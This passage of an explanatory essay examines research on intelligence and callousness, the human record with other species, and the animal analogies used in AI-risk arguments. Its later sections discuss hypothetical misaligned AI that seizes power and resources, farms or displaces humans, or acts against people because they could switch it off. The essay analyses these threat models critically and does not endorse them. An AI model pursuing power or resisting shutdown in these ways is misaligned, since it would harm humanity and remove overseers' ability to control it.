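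That analysis left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, among whom one might expect to find the most psychopaths. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues included them and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy among 27,094 people. The correlations were a little stronger for two psychiatric diagnoses that rest more on behaviour, at −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −0.11 for conduct disorder, which involves persistent misbehaviour in young people.

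Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies and again found no meaningful link between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy overall, though intelligence had a small negative correlation with the impulsive and antisocial part of psychopathy. So intelligent people seem to be slightly less impulsive but about as cold as anybody else. The evidence is much thinner for narcissism and Machiavellianism, with 15 results each, compared with 192 for psychopathy.

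Cruelty for its own sake may be different. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and self-tests, found a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism among 701 people. In the same sample, the correlation between IQ and narcissism was −0.20, well outside the range in either meta-analysis, so the sample may have been unusual.

A correlation near zero is what one would expect if intelligence and callousness were independent in the second sense, meaning uncorrelated. A large country would still have thousands of people who are both highly intelligent and highly callous. If the two traits are uncorrelated, one person in 2,500 is in the top 2 per cent for both, or 24,000 people in a country of 60 million. If the correlation is −0.07 and both traits follow bell curves, there are still about 15,500.

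An average near zero can also hide opposite trends. O'Boyle and colleagues found a slight positive correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism among students (0.08) and a slight negative one outside universities (−0.04). Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with higher verbal intelligence scored higher on the interpersonal side of psychopathy and lower on the emotional side, so they might be smoother talkers without being colder.

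None of these correlations shows whether a violent or callous disposition adds to the danger when intelligence is held fixed. The five-year follow-up of high-risk youth comes closer. Young people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to be rearrested for a violent felony, and those with higher IQs were less likely to be. For felonies in general, the interaction between psychopathic traits and IQ also helped to predict rearrest after the researchers controlled for each separately, so the effect of one seems to depend on the other. But measures of psychopathy mix coldness with impulsiveness and often count early bad behaviour. They can't separate an unfriendly attitude from aggression, and to some extent they predict later offending from earlier bad behaviour.

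### Compassion, politeness and temper

Agreeableness, one of the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, covers how well people get along with others. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, found that of the five it had the fewest and smallest links with cognitive ability. That seems to be partly because one of its components, compassion, had a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability, while another, politeness, tended to have small negative correlations with cognitive abilities.

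The 0.26 correlation between intelligence and compassion comes from 17 samples with 357,568 people, most of them probably from one very large survey, Project Talent. In an appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones say that some of their results are weaker without that survey, so the true correlation may be lower. This is still the best evidence that intelligent people are kinder on average, rather than just better behaved.

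Stanek and Ones also report on uneven temper, which is closer to the subject of violence. Its correlations averaged −0.28 with measures of verbal knowledge but only −0.11 with inductive reasoning. They think a bad temper may interfere with learning. A boy whose teacher often sends him out of class will miss lessons, and may then do badly on an intelligence test that includes vocabulary. In that case, temper would be lowering the test score, and the correlation would be weak evidence that intelligence calms people down.

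There is little sign that people with very high IQs are gentler than others. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* compares members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, with three other samples on a scale of agreeableness that covers patience and even temper. The differences were small or negligible and did not consistently favour either side. In two of the three comparisons, Mensa members were slightly more critical of other people. Mensa members may not be typical of very intelligent people, most of whom never join.

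### Regard for animals

Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007), in *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, followed 8,170 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. The participants took an intelligence test at ten and described their diet at 30. Of these, 366 (4.5 per cent) called themselves vegetarian, though a third of those ate fish or chicken. As children, the vegetarians had scored about five IQ points higher than the rest.

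Each extra 15 points of childhood IQ (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38, or by 1.20 after adjustment for sex, social class and qualifications. The effect was small and vegetarianism was rare, so even without the adjustment, a child with an IQ of 115 had only about a 6 per cent chance of becoming vegetarian. The nine vegans, who avoid all animal products, had an average childhood IQ of 95, lower than that of the meat-eaters. Nine people are too few to support any conclusion, but their scores don't support the idea that intelligence leads people to take animals more seriously.

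Vegetarianism is a rough measure of regard for animals, since people also give up meat for their health. Gale and colleagues suggest that its link with intelligence may be one more difference in lifestyle, like the choice of newspaper. But some of their other findings suggest an ethical motive. The vegetarians earned no more than other people despite having better qualifications, and they were more likely to work in charities, local government or education. Diet is still no guide to temper, because most meat-eaters never kill an animal themselves and a vegetarian can still hurt one in anger.

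Other researchers have studied habits of thought instead of IQ. According to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, people who have pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities score higher on open-minded thinking and on enjoyment of hard thinking. They also recognise fear in other people's faces better than the general public does, as do people who donate a kidney to a stranger. So good reasoning and sensitivity to distress may both contribute to unusual concern for others. Similarly, *Personality traits and meat consumption* cites work in which people with more empathic concern felt more discomfort at cruelty to animals.

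### Whether these trends count against orthogonality

People who discuss AI online have argued about what the human correlations mean for the orthogonality thesis. Some think writers on AI risk have neglected criminology. They argue that if more intelligent people are less violent and less criminal, anyone who expects no such pattern in machines should explain why humans are different.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes a related objection from Aaronson, a computer scientist, who thinks that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice must give up the idea that education and knowledge make people morally better. This doesn't quite follow, because schools teach values as well as facts, so education could improve people even if raw intelligence did not. The British study slightly supports that reading. Adjusting for qualifications alone cut the odds ratio for vegetarianism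 from 1.38 to 1.16, a bigger drop than adjusting for social class. But intelligent children also tend to get more qualifications, so intelligence may simply have its effect through education.

Defenders of the thesis reply that it concerns which minds are possible, so no correlation among humans could refute it. They add that humans are a tiny and peculiar sample of possible minds. One participant suggested that clever people may converge in their values because they reflect more on desires that evolution gave to everyone. An AI without those desires would have nothing similar to converge on.

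These replies defend the thesis but leave open how a real AI is likely to behave. The main objection to using the human data to predict this is that the trend may not continue far beyond the human range. One defender used rockets as a comparison. Big rockets like the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, blow up less often than small ones from start-ups, but it doesn't follow that a rocket a hundred times bigger than a Saturn V would be safe. An opponent answered that big rockets are safer because their builders spend more on testing them, and that no similar explanation applies to intelligent people.

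The data cover only levels of intelligence far below superintelligence. The Swedish test gives the same top score to about the most intelligent 4 per cent of men, so the study can't show whether the trend continues within that group. The highest band in the English survey ended at an IQ of 129.

Whether the trend would continue depends on its cause. Intelligent people tend to find well-paid work, so they have less need to rob anyone and more to lose by going to prison. That explanation wouldn't apply to an agent that nobody could punish and that could gain more by force than by working. Intelligent people may also be better at avoiding arrest, in which case part of the trend is an illusion that greater intelligence would strengthen. Or they may be better at talking their way out of a quarrel or finding an alternative to violence. This last explanation is the most likely to apply to AI, because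 a more capable system should also see more alternatives to force, but the system would still need a reason to prefer them when force was easier.

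## The record of how humans have treated other species

Most of the harm that humans do to other animals comes from hunting, fishing, farming and clearing land. Very little comes from hostility, such as anger, hatred or pleasure in the victim's suffering. A slaughterhouse worker can use violence all day without feeling any of these. People who argue about AI draw on this record because humans are the only known highly intelligent species living among much weaker ones.

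### Hunting and fishing

Humans kill adult animals at much higher rates than other predators do. *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that predators kill each year. The median rates for humans were up to 14 times those for other predators, and humans killed fish and land carnivores especially heavily. Losing adults harms a population most because adults do the breeding.

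Human hunters kill deer and other plant-eaters at about the same rate as wild predators do, according to Raincoast's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). But they kill large carnivores at nine times the rate of other predators, mainly for trophies and to remove competitors. Hostility is most plausible as a motive for killing carnivores, since many farmers hate wolves, though a farmer who shoots one may only want to protect his lambs.

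In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) counted the vertebrate species that people take from the wild, dead or alive. They found 14,663, or 31 per cent of the species they examined. Compared with 19 other predators over the same areas, humans took about 5 to 300 times as many species. This use threatens 39 per cent of the species people take.

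People kill only about 55 per cent of these species for food. Of the land species they use, they take 74 per cent as pets, 39 per cent for food and 8 per cent for sport or collections, with some species in more than one group. Most people who buy wild parrots are presumably fond of them, but the birds are still lost from the forest, so fondness for animals is one of the causes of harm.

### The extinction of large mammals

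Humans may have wiped out most of the largest land mammals long before guns existed. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing at least a tonne survived to the year 1000. They argue that humans were the main cause, because the extinctions mostly spared small animals and happened at very different times on different continents, often after people arrived. Nothing similar had happened for at least 30 million years, although the climate had changed many times. Genetic evidence in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* also links population declines among the surviving large species to the spread of humans rather than to climate.

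Many researchers are unconvinced that humans were the main cause of the late Quaternary extinctions of large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers, of which 82 attribute the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both. About a third identify no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favour humans over climate about two to one, while the reverse is true in journals on ice-age geology. These counts measure disagreement, not the strength of the evidence. There is much less disagreement about islands, where almost all the studies attribute extinctions to humans. In New Zealand, for example, the giant flightless moas died out within about two centuries of people's arrival.

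Even if humans were responsible for the extinctions, they need not have been especially ferocious. Suppose a population of mammoths would grow by 3 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 4 per cent a year. The population then shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, which halves it in 70 years and leaves one mammoth in a thousand after 700. No hunter would live long enough to see much of the decline. People may even have respected and valued their large prey, as Svenning and colleagues infer from how many large animals appear in prehistoric art.

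### Loss of habitat

Among land mammals, habitat loss is a more common cause of decline than hunting. Cox, Gardner and Gaston (2023), in *Diel niche variation in mammalian declines in the Anthropocene*, examined 5,032 species, of which about 2,100 were in decline. Habitat loss contributed to the decline of 86 to 91 per cent of these species, depending on the time of day when they are active. Conflict with people, such as farmers killing predators, contributed in fewer than 8 per cent. Many species face several threats at once, so the shares can total more than 100 per cent.

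The figure for conflict is probably the closest measure of hostility, though a rough one. It includes farmers who only want to protect their crops, and it leaves out any hatred behind killings that count as hunting. It also measures how many species are affected, which may be very different from how many animals die.

Direct killing matters more for some animals and in some places. In Iran, it predicts the decline of mammals better than any other factor, according to *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran*, though small species suffer mainly from habitat loss. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* reports that hunting is a primary threat to 301 of the 1,169 land mammal species at risk of extinction worldwide, about a quarter.

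Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked changes in land and sea use as the largest cause of wildlife loss overall and direct exploitation as the second largest, but the gap was too small to be sure of the order. Land-use change was clearly the bigger cause on land, while exploitation, such as fishing, ranked first at sea.

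A builder who drains a marsh may never see the newts that live in it. A mild temper or a fondness for newts would not lead him to spare them unless he knew they were there.

### Farming

Farming and fishing account for by far the most vertebrates that people deliberately kill.

| Animals | Number killed or caught | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | 78–171 billion | 2019 |
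| Wild fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion a year | 2000–2019 |

The figure for land animals comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. It equals about 11 animals for every person on Earth, most of them chickens. Our World in Data notes in *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* that it leaves out deaths such as those of male chicks in the egg industry. The fish figures come from *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) and *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024). They are much rougher because the fishing industry records fish in tonnes, so the researchers had to divide by estimated weights per fish.

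Slaughter is violent, and people plan it for gain, so in that respect it resembles proactive aggression. But someone who couldn't bring herself to wring a hen's neck can still buy a chicken every week, because her aversion to violence has little effect on what she pays others to do.

Farming has also changed which mammals exist. By weight, wild species now make up 5 per cent of the world's mammals, humans 36 per cent, and livestock and pets 59 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

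Estimates for wild mammals are uncertain. Using an alternative method, Santini and colleagues estimate that just 158 land species weigh 55 million tonnes in total, more than double the usual figure for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call the results unreasonably high. Even 55 million tonnes would raise the wild share to only about 8 per cent.

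In 1850, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild sea mammals have declined by about 70 per cent by weight, but only about 2 per cent of their species have died out, so counting extinctions misses most of the loss.

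These shares show how far humans dominate other mammals, but they are a poor measure of harm. Much of the change came from breeding more cattle and pigs, not from killing wild animals. Cattle are thriving as a species, but most beef cattle die young. How dangerous humans are to other animals therefore depends on whether one counts harm to species or to individuals.

### Deliberate cruelty

Nobody keeps a reliable worldwide count of the animals that people hurt in anger or for fun. Even if such cruelty killed a hundred million animals a year, that would be about 0.1 per cent of the number of land animals that people slaughter for food. Counting deaths may understate the harm, because a cruel death can involve great suffering, but a hen can also suffer for a year in a cage designed only to produce cheap eggs.

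Cruelty to animals was once a normal public entertainment. Londoners paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear until Parliament banned bear-baiting in 1835. Bullfighting survives in a few countries, and cockfighting is legal in some others.

### Species that recovered

Mountain gorillas came close to extinction and have since recovered with human help. In the Virunga Mountains, home to one of the two remaining populations, their number rose from 242 in 1981 to 480 in 2010 and 604 at the next census, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). IGCP (2025), a coalition of conservation groups, reports that the total reached 1,063 by 2018, including the other population in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. Preliminary results from a newer census show further growth in Uganda, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain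 gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, gives part of the credit to a scheme that shares income from gorilla tourism with the people who live nearby, which makes a live gorilla worth more to them than a dead one. Baluku also counts diseases caught from people among the biggest threats to gorillas, so even tourists who love gorillas may fatally infect them.

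Large animals have also returned to Europe. Since the early 1960s, wolves have become at least 19 times as numerous, while beavers and European bison have each increased more than 160-fold, according to figures that Svenning and colleagues cite. The increases are so large partly because very few of these animals were left at the start. Svenning and colleagues attribute the recovery to greater tolerance.

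Whaling has fallen sharply since the early 1960s. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, including more than 70,000 a year in the early 1960s. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985–86 season, and since about 1990 whalers have killed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Humpback whales off Brazil have recovered from a few hundred in the 1950s to about 25,000.

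### Why treatment changes

None of these recoveries can owe much to higher intelligence, since the people who now protect wolves are the grandchildren of those who shot them. IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and health, but far too little to explain such large changes. Comparisons between periods and societies therefore come closer than most evidence to holding intelligence fixed.

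The difference between societies can be just as large. Darimont and colleagues cite an analysis of about 800,000 kills by present-day subsistence hunters, who took 504 vertebrate species, about 3 per cent of the number that humanity uses. These hunters are presumably no less intelligent than people in industrial societies, but they have less access to world markets and industrial equipment, and they prefer a small number of large animals. The 504 species are the combined total for many small communities, so each community probably hunts far fewer.

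Whaling shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes of a change. By the time the moratorium began, catches had fallen by more than four-fifths from their peak. Whalers were running out of whales, manufacturers had found cheaper vegetable oils to replace whale oil in margarine, and campaigners had persuaded much of the public that whaling was wrong. The moratorium probably still made a difference, because catches stayed low even after some species had recovered enough to be worth hunting again.

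Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially. Both are rich, well-educated countries with very low murder rates, so none of these advantages guarantees that a society will leave whales alone.

Wealth can help or harm other species. Rich countries can afford to compensate farmers for sheep eaten by wolves, and few of their voters keep sheep. But people who get richer usually buy more meat. Americans eat roughly 20 times as much meat per person as Indians, a difference that reflects both income and religion.

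The number of animals a country slaughters is a poor measure of how aggressive its people are. Denmark slaughters about 2.4 pigs a year per inhabitant, and New Zealand almost one cow, because both countries export a lot of meat.

Gentler dispositions may explain more of the decline in public cruelty. Historians estimate that the murder rate in Western Europe fell from roughly 20–40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to 1–2 in the twentieth century. Bear-baiting and similar entertainments largely disappeared over the same period. These changes are probably related, though stronger states could have suppressed both without making anybody gentler.

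Some societies have come to treat some animals better while killing more of others, which a general change in temper can't explain. Europeans now tolerate wolves, yet they slaughter more chickens per person than they used to. The difference seems to depend on how much people would have to give up. Few Europeans lose anything when a wolf survives, whereas going without chicken would change what many of them eat every week. Better attitudes have influenced how farmers keep animals, as when the European Union banned bare battery cages for laying hens from 2012, but they haven't stopped the number of animals from rising.

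### Caring about animals and eating them

Many people care about animals and dislike hurting them but eat them anyway, which psychologists call the "meat paradox." In one experiment, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave some volunteers dried beef and others nuts, then asked about their views on animals. Those who had eaten beef expressed less moral concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower.

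In later experiments, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to animals they considered suitable to eat. Meat-eaters also played down the mental abilities of cows and sheep after being reminded that meat production makes animals suffer, and did so more when they expected to eat meat soon. Other researchers found that people felt more empathy for a roast pig, and were less willing to eat it, when its head was still attached.

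These experiments suggest that people can give less weight to an animal's welfare when they stand to gain from harming it. Someone who scores well on a questionnaire about kindness to animals may therefore treat them much worse than the score suggests. But the experiments measured small shifts in opinion over a few minutes, so they can't show how much of the world's meat-eating depends on this kind of self-deception.

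People who buy factory-farmed bacon may not care about pigs. A shopper who gives a pig's welfare no weight in the decision has no friendly attitude towards that pig, whatever her feelings, so the paradox is better evidence about warm feelings than about friendly attitudes in the strict sense. But some of these shoppers would pay extra for free-range bacon, or drive an injured hedgehog to a vet. Their concern affects some decisions and is too weak, or too far from their thoughts, to affect others, and a little concern prevents harm only when the harm brings little benefit.

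### What one species can show

The record shows that an agent can do immense harm with hardly any hostility. It is much less informative about how much of the harm comes from intelligence, because so much else changed as people's practical knowledge grew. Since 1850 the human population has grown more than sixfold, and people have acquired chainsaws, factory ships and refrigerated lorries. *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* notes that firearms alone greatly increased hunters' efficiency. Individual people are hardly more intelligent than they were in 1850, so most of the increase in harm must come from greater power and numbers, although much of that power comes from tools that a less intelligent species would never have invented.

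The effect of temperament is just as hard to isolate. If Wrangham is right that humans seldom lash out but readily plan violence, either trait could have contributed to how humans have treated other species. People who rarely lose their tempers can cooperate in the large groups needed to build fishing fleets, so being gentle with one another may have made humans more dangerous to fish.

Separating these causes would require comparing humans with a second species that was about as intelligent but had a different temperament. The nearest candidates are extinct. Svenning and colleagues mention emerging evidence that earlier human relatives began driving large animals to extinction before *Homo sapiens* did, but nobody can tell from a fossil skull how aggressive those relatives were.

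## Comparisons with animals used to warn about AI

Many people who warn about AI use humans' treatment of other species to argue how a more intelligent AI might treat humans. The best-known comparisons involve gorillas, chimpanzees, ants and farm animals. These comparisons support different conclusions, although people often conflate them, and only some depend on human violence.

### How an argument by analogy works

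In an argument by analogy, a person identifies features that a familiar case, the source, shares with a less familiar one, the target, and infers that the target also has some further property of the source. For example, somebody might reason that chocolate is safe for dogs because it is safe for people and dogs are mammals with much the same organs.

The conclusion is false because dogs break down theobromine, a stimulant in chocolate, much more slowly than people do. This difference outweighs thousands of similarities because it affects whether chocolate is poisonous. Dogs also differ from people in having tails, but tails don't affect whether chocolate is poisonous. To tell which differences are relevant, one has to know what causes the property in the source. A difference can also matter for one conclusion and not for another. For example, the slow breakdown of theobromine is no reason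 to doubt that a knife sharp enough to cut a person will cut a dog.

Humans may have harmed animals because of intelligence (or the power that came with it), a readiness to use force, or indifference. The lesson for AI depends on which trait was responsible. One test is to imagine that a species just as intelligent and no fonder of animals, but much less ready to use force, had evolved in our place. If animals would have fared equally badly, the warning doesn't depend on human aggression, and a mild temper in an AI would do little to protect us.

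| Comparison | Source | Target | Property carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Gorillas in a world run by humans | Humans in a world with superintelligent AI | The less intelligent species loses control of its future |
| Chimpanzees | The gap between chimpanzees and humans | The gap between humans and AI | Much greater intelligence brings much greater power |
| Ants | Ants under a building site | Humans in the way of an AI's project | The stronger kills the weaker without ill will |
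| Farm animals | Animals that people breed and slaughter | Humans whom an AI finds useful | The stronger uses the weaker as a resource |

### Gorillas and loss of control

Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas happened to produce the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy once some machines are much more intelligent than humans.

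Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build machines with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that we face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things far more powerful than ourselves. As with his coffee-fetching robot, the danger comes from badly specified objectives, not from hostility.

The relevant point in the comparison is that gorillas depend on what people decide. The recovery of the mountain gorillas is consistent with this, since it happened because people decided to protect them, and people could decide otherwise.

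A gentler species with humans' tools would have had just as much control over the gorillas' future. A species that refused all force might never have gained that control, since early humans had to drive off leopards. The gorillas would probably have lived better under the gentler species, because it would have shot fewer of them. Aggression therefore has a large effect on how the stronger party uses its control, but much less on whether it has control.

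Transpolitica lists technology, numbers and cunning as three ways humans control physically stronger animals. An AI could have all three, including numbers, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a program. "Intelligence gives us power" is shorthand for these advantages, since a lone unarmed human could not overpower a gorilla, however clever the human is.

The comparison has reached mainstream commentary. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) argues that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution itself. Human evolution shows that one species can displace its relatives, but it is a poor guide to how likely AI is to do the same to humans, since nearly all the species that ever evolved never did so.

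### Chimpanzees and the power of intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human level, and complained that people who expect it to do so treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

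Yudkowsky used an air conditioner to illustrate a gap in understanding. Somebody in 1517 shown the design for one could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. He thinks the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that this was like inferring from the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets that no human could walk on the Moon. He compared humans to cars of the same make and model with slightly different ornaments, and argued that the differences among humans show little about what a differently designed mind could do.

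The chimpanzees serve here as a counterexample. If an argument against superhuman AI would also prove that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees, something is wrong with the argument. This logic is sound and one case is enough for it, but it only removes an objection. Yudkowsky wrote that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

The comparison doesn't depend on human aggression, because a gentle but highly intelligent species could also have reached the Moon. It therefore doesn't indicate how a more intelligent being would treat weaker ones, and anyone who wants to warn of harm has to add a claim about motives.

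### Ants and indifference

The ant comparison illustrates how a stronger agent could harm weaker beings without malice. In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris said that people don't hate ants and sometimes step over them, but destroy them without qualms when putting up a building. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the example of a hydroelectric dam that floods an anthill.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a broader version in a 2026 news interview, according to Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* He described AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", gathering power and using up resources until people could no longer live on Earth, with the excuse that it was nothing personal. One of the presenters compared this to finding an ant in her kitchen. She kills it and puts down poison for the others because she doesn't want them there, not because she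 hates ants.

A builder who pours concrete over an ant nest may not know it exists, and a mild temper wouldn't make him look for it. The presenter knows about the ants in her kitchen and kills them on purpose to get them out of the way. She does this calmly, but it fits the definition of proactive aggression. Someone with a stronger aversion to killing could carry the ants outside, put away the sugar and seal the crack by the window. A gentler species would therefore have killed fewer ants in kitchens but about as many under buildings.

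Protecting the ants on a building site would take an unusually demanding kind of gentleness. Some Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects. They are averse even to harm they don't intend, so they watch for it. An AI with a similar disposition would be much safer than one that merely disliked attacking people.

Humans also differ from ants in ways that affect the conclusion. An AI trained on human writing would almost certainly know that people exist and object to dying, so any harm it did to them would be more like the presenter's than the builder's. On the other hand, people might be able to switch off an AI, which gives it a reason to act against them. A builder has no such reason to act against ants, because they can't stop a bulldozer.

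Humans have not come close to wiping out ants. Entomologists estimate that about 20 quadrillion are alive, more than two million for each person. Ants are small and breed quickly, and buildings and roads cover only about 1 per cent of the land. Taken literally, the comparison between how humans treat ants and how indifferent AI would treat humans suggests that AI would kill the people in its way and leave the rest alone. Soares concludes that humans would go extinct because he assumes that AI would use so much of the planet that they would have nowhere else to live. That may be right, but the comparison with ants is not evidence of how much of the planet AI would use.

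### Farm animals and use as a resource

Rise for Animals, an American animal-rights group, thinks extinction may not be the worst outcome. It warns of "human farming", in which AI would breed, confine and slaughter people, or use them for labour, as people now do with animals.

This warning combines an analogy with a causal claim. The group argues that AI learns from human writing that more intelligent beings are entitled to exploit less intelligent ones, and could then apply the principle to humans. It also points out that some farms already use AI to monitor, feed and slaughter animals. The causal claim doesn't depend on the analogy, and researchers could test it by checking whether models trained on such writing become more willing to sacrifice people. But the same writing mostly treats humans as the one species that nobody may farm, so a model that absorbed human prejudices could just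 as easily absorb the one in favour of humans.

People farm chickens rather than gorillas because chickens turn grain into meat and eggs more cheaply than anything else does. The comparison with farmed animals therefore holds only if humans could supply something that an AI couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. That might be true of human labour for a while, but it becomes less likely as machines improve. As tractors and cars replaced horses and mules in the United States, their number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A stronger party has no reason to farm a weaker one that is useless to it, but it may still neglect it or clear it away.

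Human aggression matters more to the comparison with farmed animals than to the others. Raising animals for meat means deliberately confining and killing them, year after year. A species that couldn't bear to do this, or to pay others to do it, would have had no meat industry, even if it cared no more about the animals' welfare than people do. To protect weaker beings from an AI, such an aversion would also have to cover killing by others, because the AI could leave the unpleasant work to simpler machines, as most meat-eaters leave it to slaughterhouses.

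### The objection that humans are a single case

The gorilla and chimpanzee comparisons both seem to rely on a general rule that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, objects that this rule rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards and are presumably more intelligent than either, but they don't dominate these animals, which quite often kill them. Its writer knew of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the rest.

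On this view, humans have something beyond greater intelligence that divides them from other animals. The writer considered it an open question whether there might be another divide between humans and future AI, and had seen no good reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that there would be.

Readers suggested several things that might have put humans across the divide, including better weapons, shelter and stored food, and the ability to remember a great deal and cooperate in large groups. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Soares said that somebody watching primates evolve would have seen some that were clever in certain ways and foolish in others, and could hardly have told when they were about to become able to build a civilisation. A chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's. Soares concluded that nobody knows where the equivalent divide is for AI, or whether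 there is one.

This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the line exists. If nobody can tell where it is, AI might cross it soon or never.

A better reply is that the sample is larger than one if the comparison is about power instead of intelligence. History has many cases of people with better weapons and organisation overpowering others who were just as intelligent. These cases support Russell's worry about losing control to something more powerful, but they weaken the case that intelligence is the direct cause. Because the conquerors were usually violent, these cases are also a worse guide to what a gentle but powerful agent would do.

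Another reader questioned whether the cleverer side must win. People who warn about AI often use chess as a model. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the better player nearly always wins. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can beat a much cleverer opponent, because the opponent must then swerve to avoid a deadly crash.

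The trick works only if the opponent sees it and fears the crash. An AI with copies of itself elsewhere might not fear the crash much. But if humans could make such a threat credible, they would be able to retaliate, and the comparisons with gorillas and ants would not apply.

### The objection that power came from culture

Chollet's main objection was that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". He wrote that a clever human who grew up alone in the jungle would be no more than a hairless ape, and that a superhuman AI would depend on its surroundings in the same way.

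Some readers of the essay on chimpanzees made the same case, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. As one of them summarised it, chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory, but humans are unusually good at learning by imitation, so each generation can add to what earlier ones knew. European explorers with large brains and good educations died where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned the local techniques. Some small, isolated societies forgot how to build complex boats.

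Another reader quoted David Chapman, who writes about AI, as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The timing partly supports him. If *Homo sapiens* appeared 200,000 years ago and farming began 12,000 years ago, the species spent 94 per cent of its history without farming, and its brain has changed far too little since then to explain factories and rockets. But Chapman exaggerates. Hunter-gatherers had fire, cooking and sophisticated tools, and if they helped to wipe out the mammoths, they were already far more powerful than any chimpanzee.

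If the objection is right, one might infer that AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. One reader drew this conclusion, arguing that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that since humans already do, AI could only do it faster.

One of Yudkowsky's replies to Chollet concerned children who grow up without human contact and never fully develop language. He compared their case to that of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, which doesn't develop well without visual input. He argued that this doesn't mean the input contains all the instructions for seeing. Natural selection wouldn't favor a brain that could manage without something that was always there. So people's need for culture doesn't show how much of their intelligence lies in that culture.

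He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed what human players had learned over many generations. This shows that AI doesn't always need human culture. But the rules of Go are simple, and a computer can play millions of games a day. No one can run millions of epidemics or elections to see what works, so progress in such subjects may depend more on slow experience.

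His other example was a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Evidently, adding more brains does not improve play in proportion to their number. However, Kasparov had learned from the same books and past games as his opponents, so the match shows how badly crowds combine their abilities, not how well an individual does without culture.

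The most convincing reply is that AI already has much of human culture, because developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If culture is what made humans powerful, an AI doesn't have to start from nothing as a human in the jungle would. It may still lack knowledge that people rarely write down, such as the feel of working bronze.

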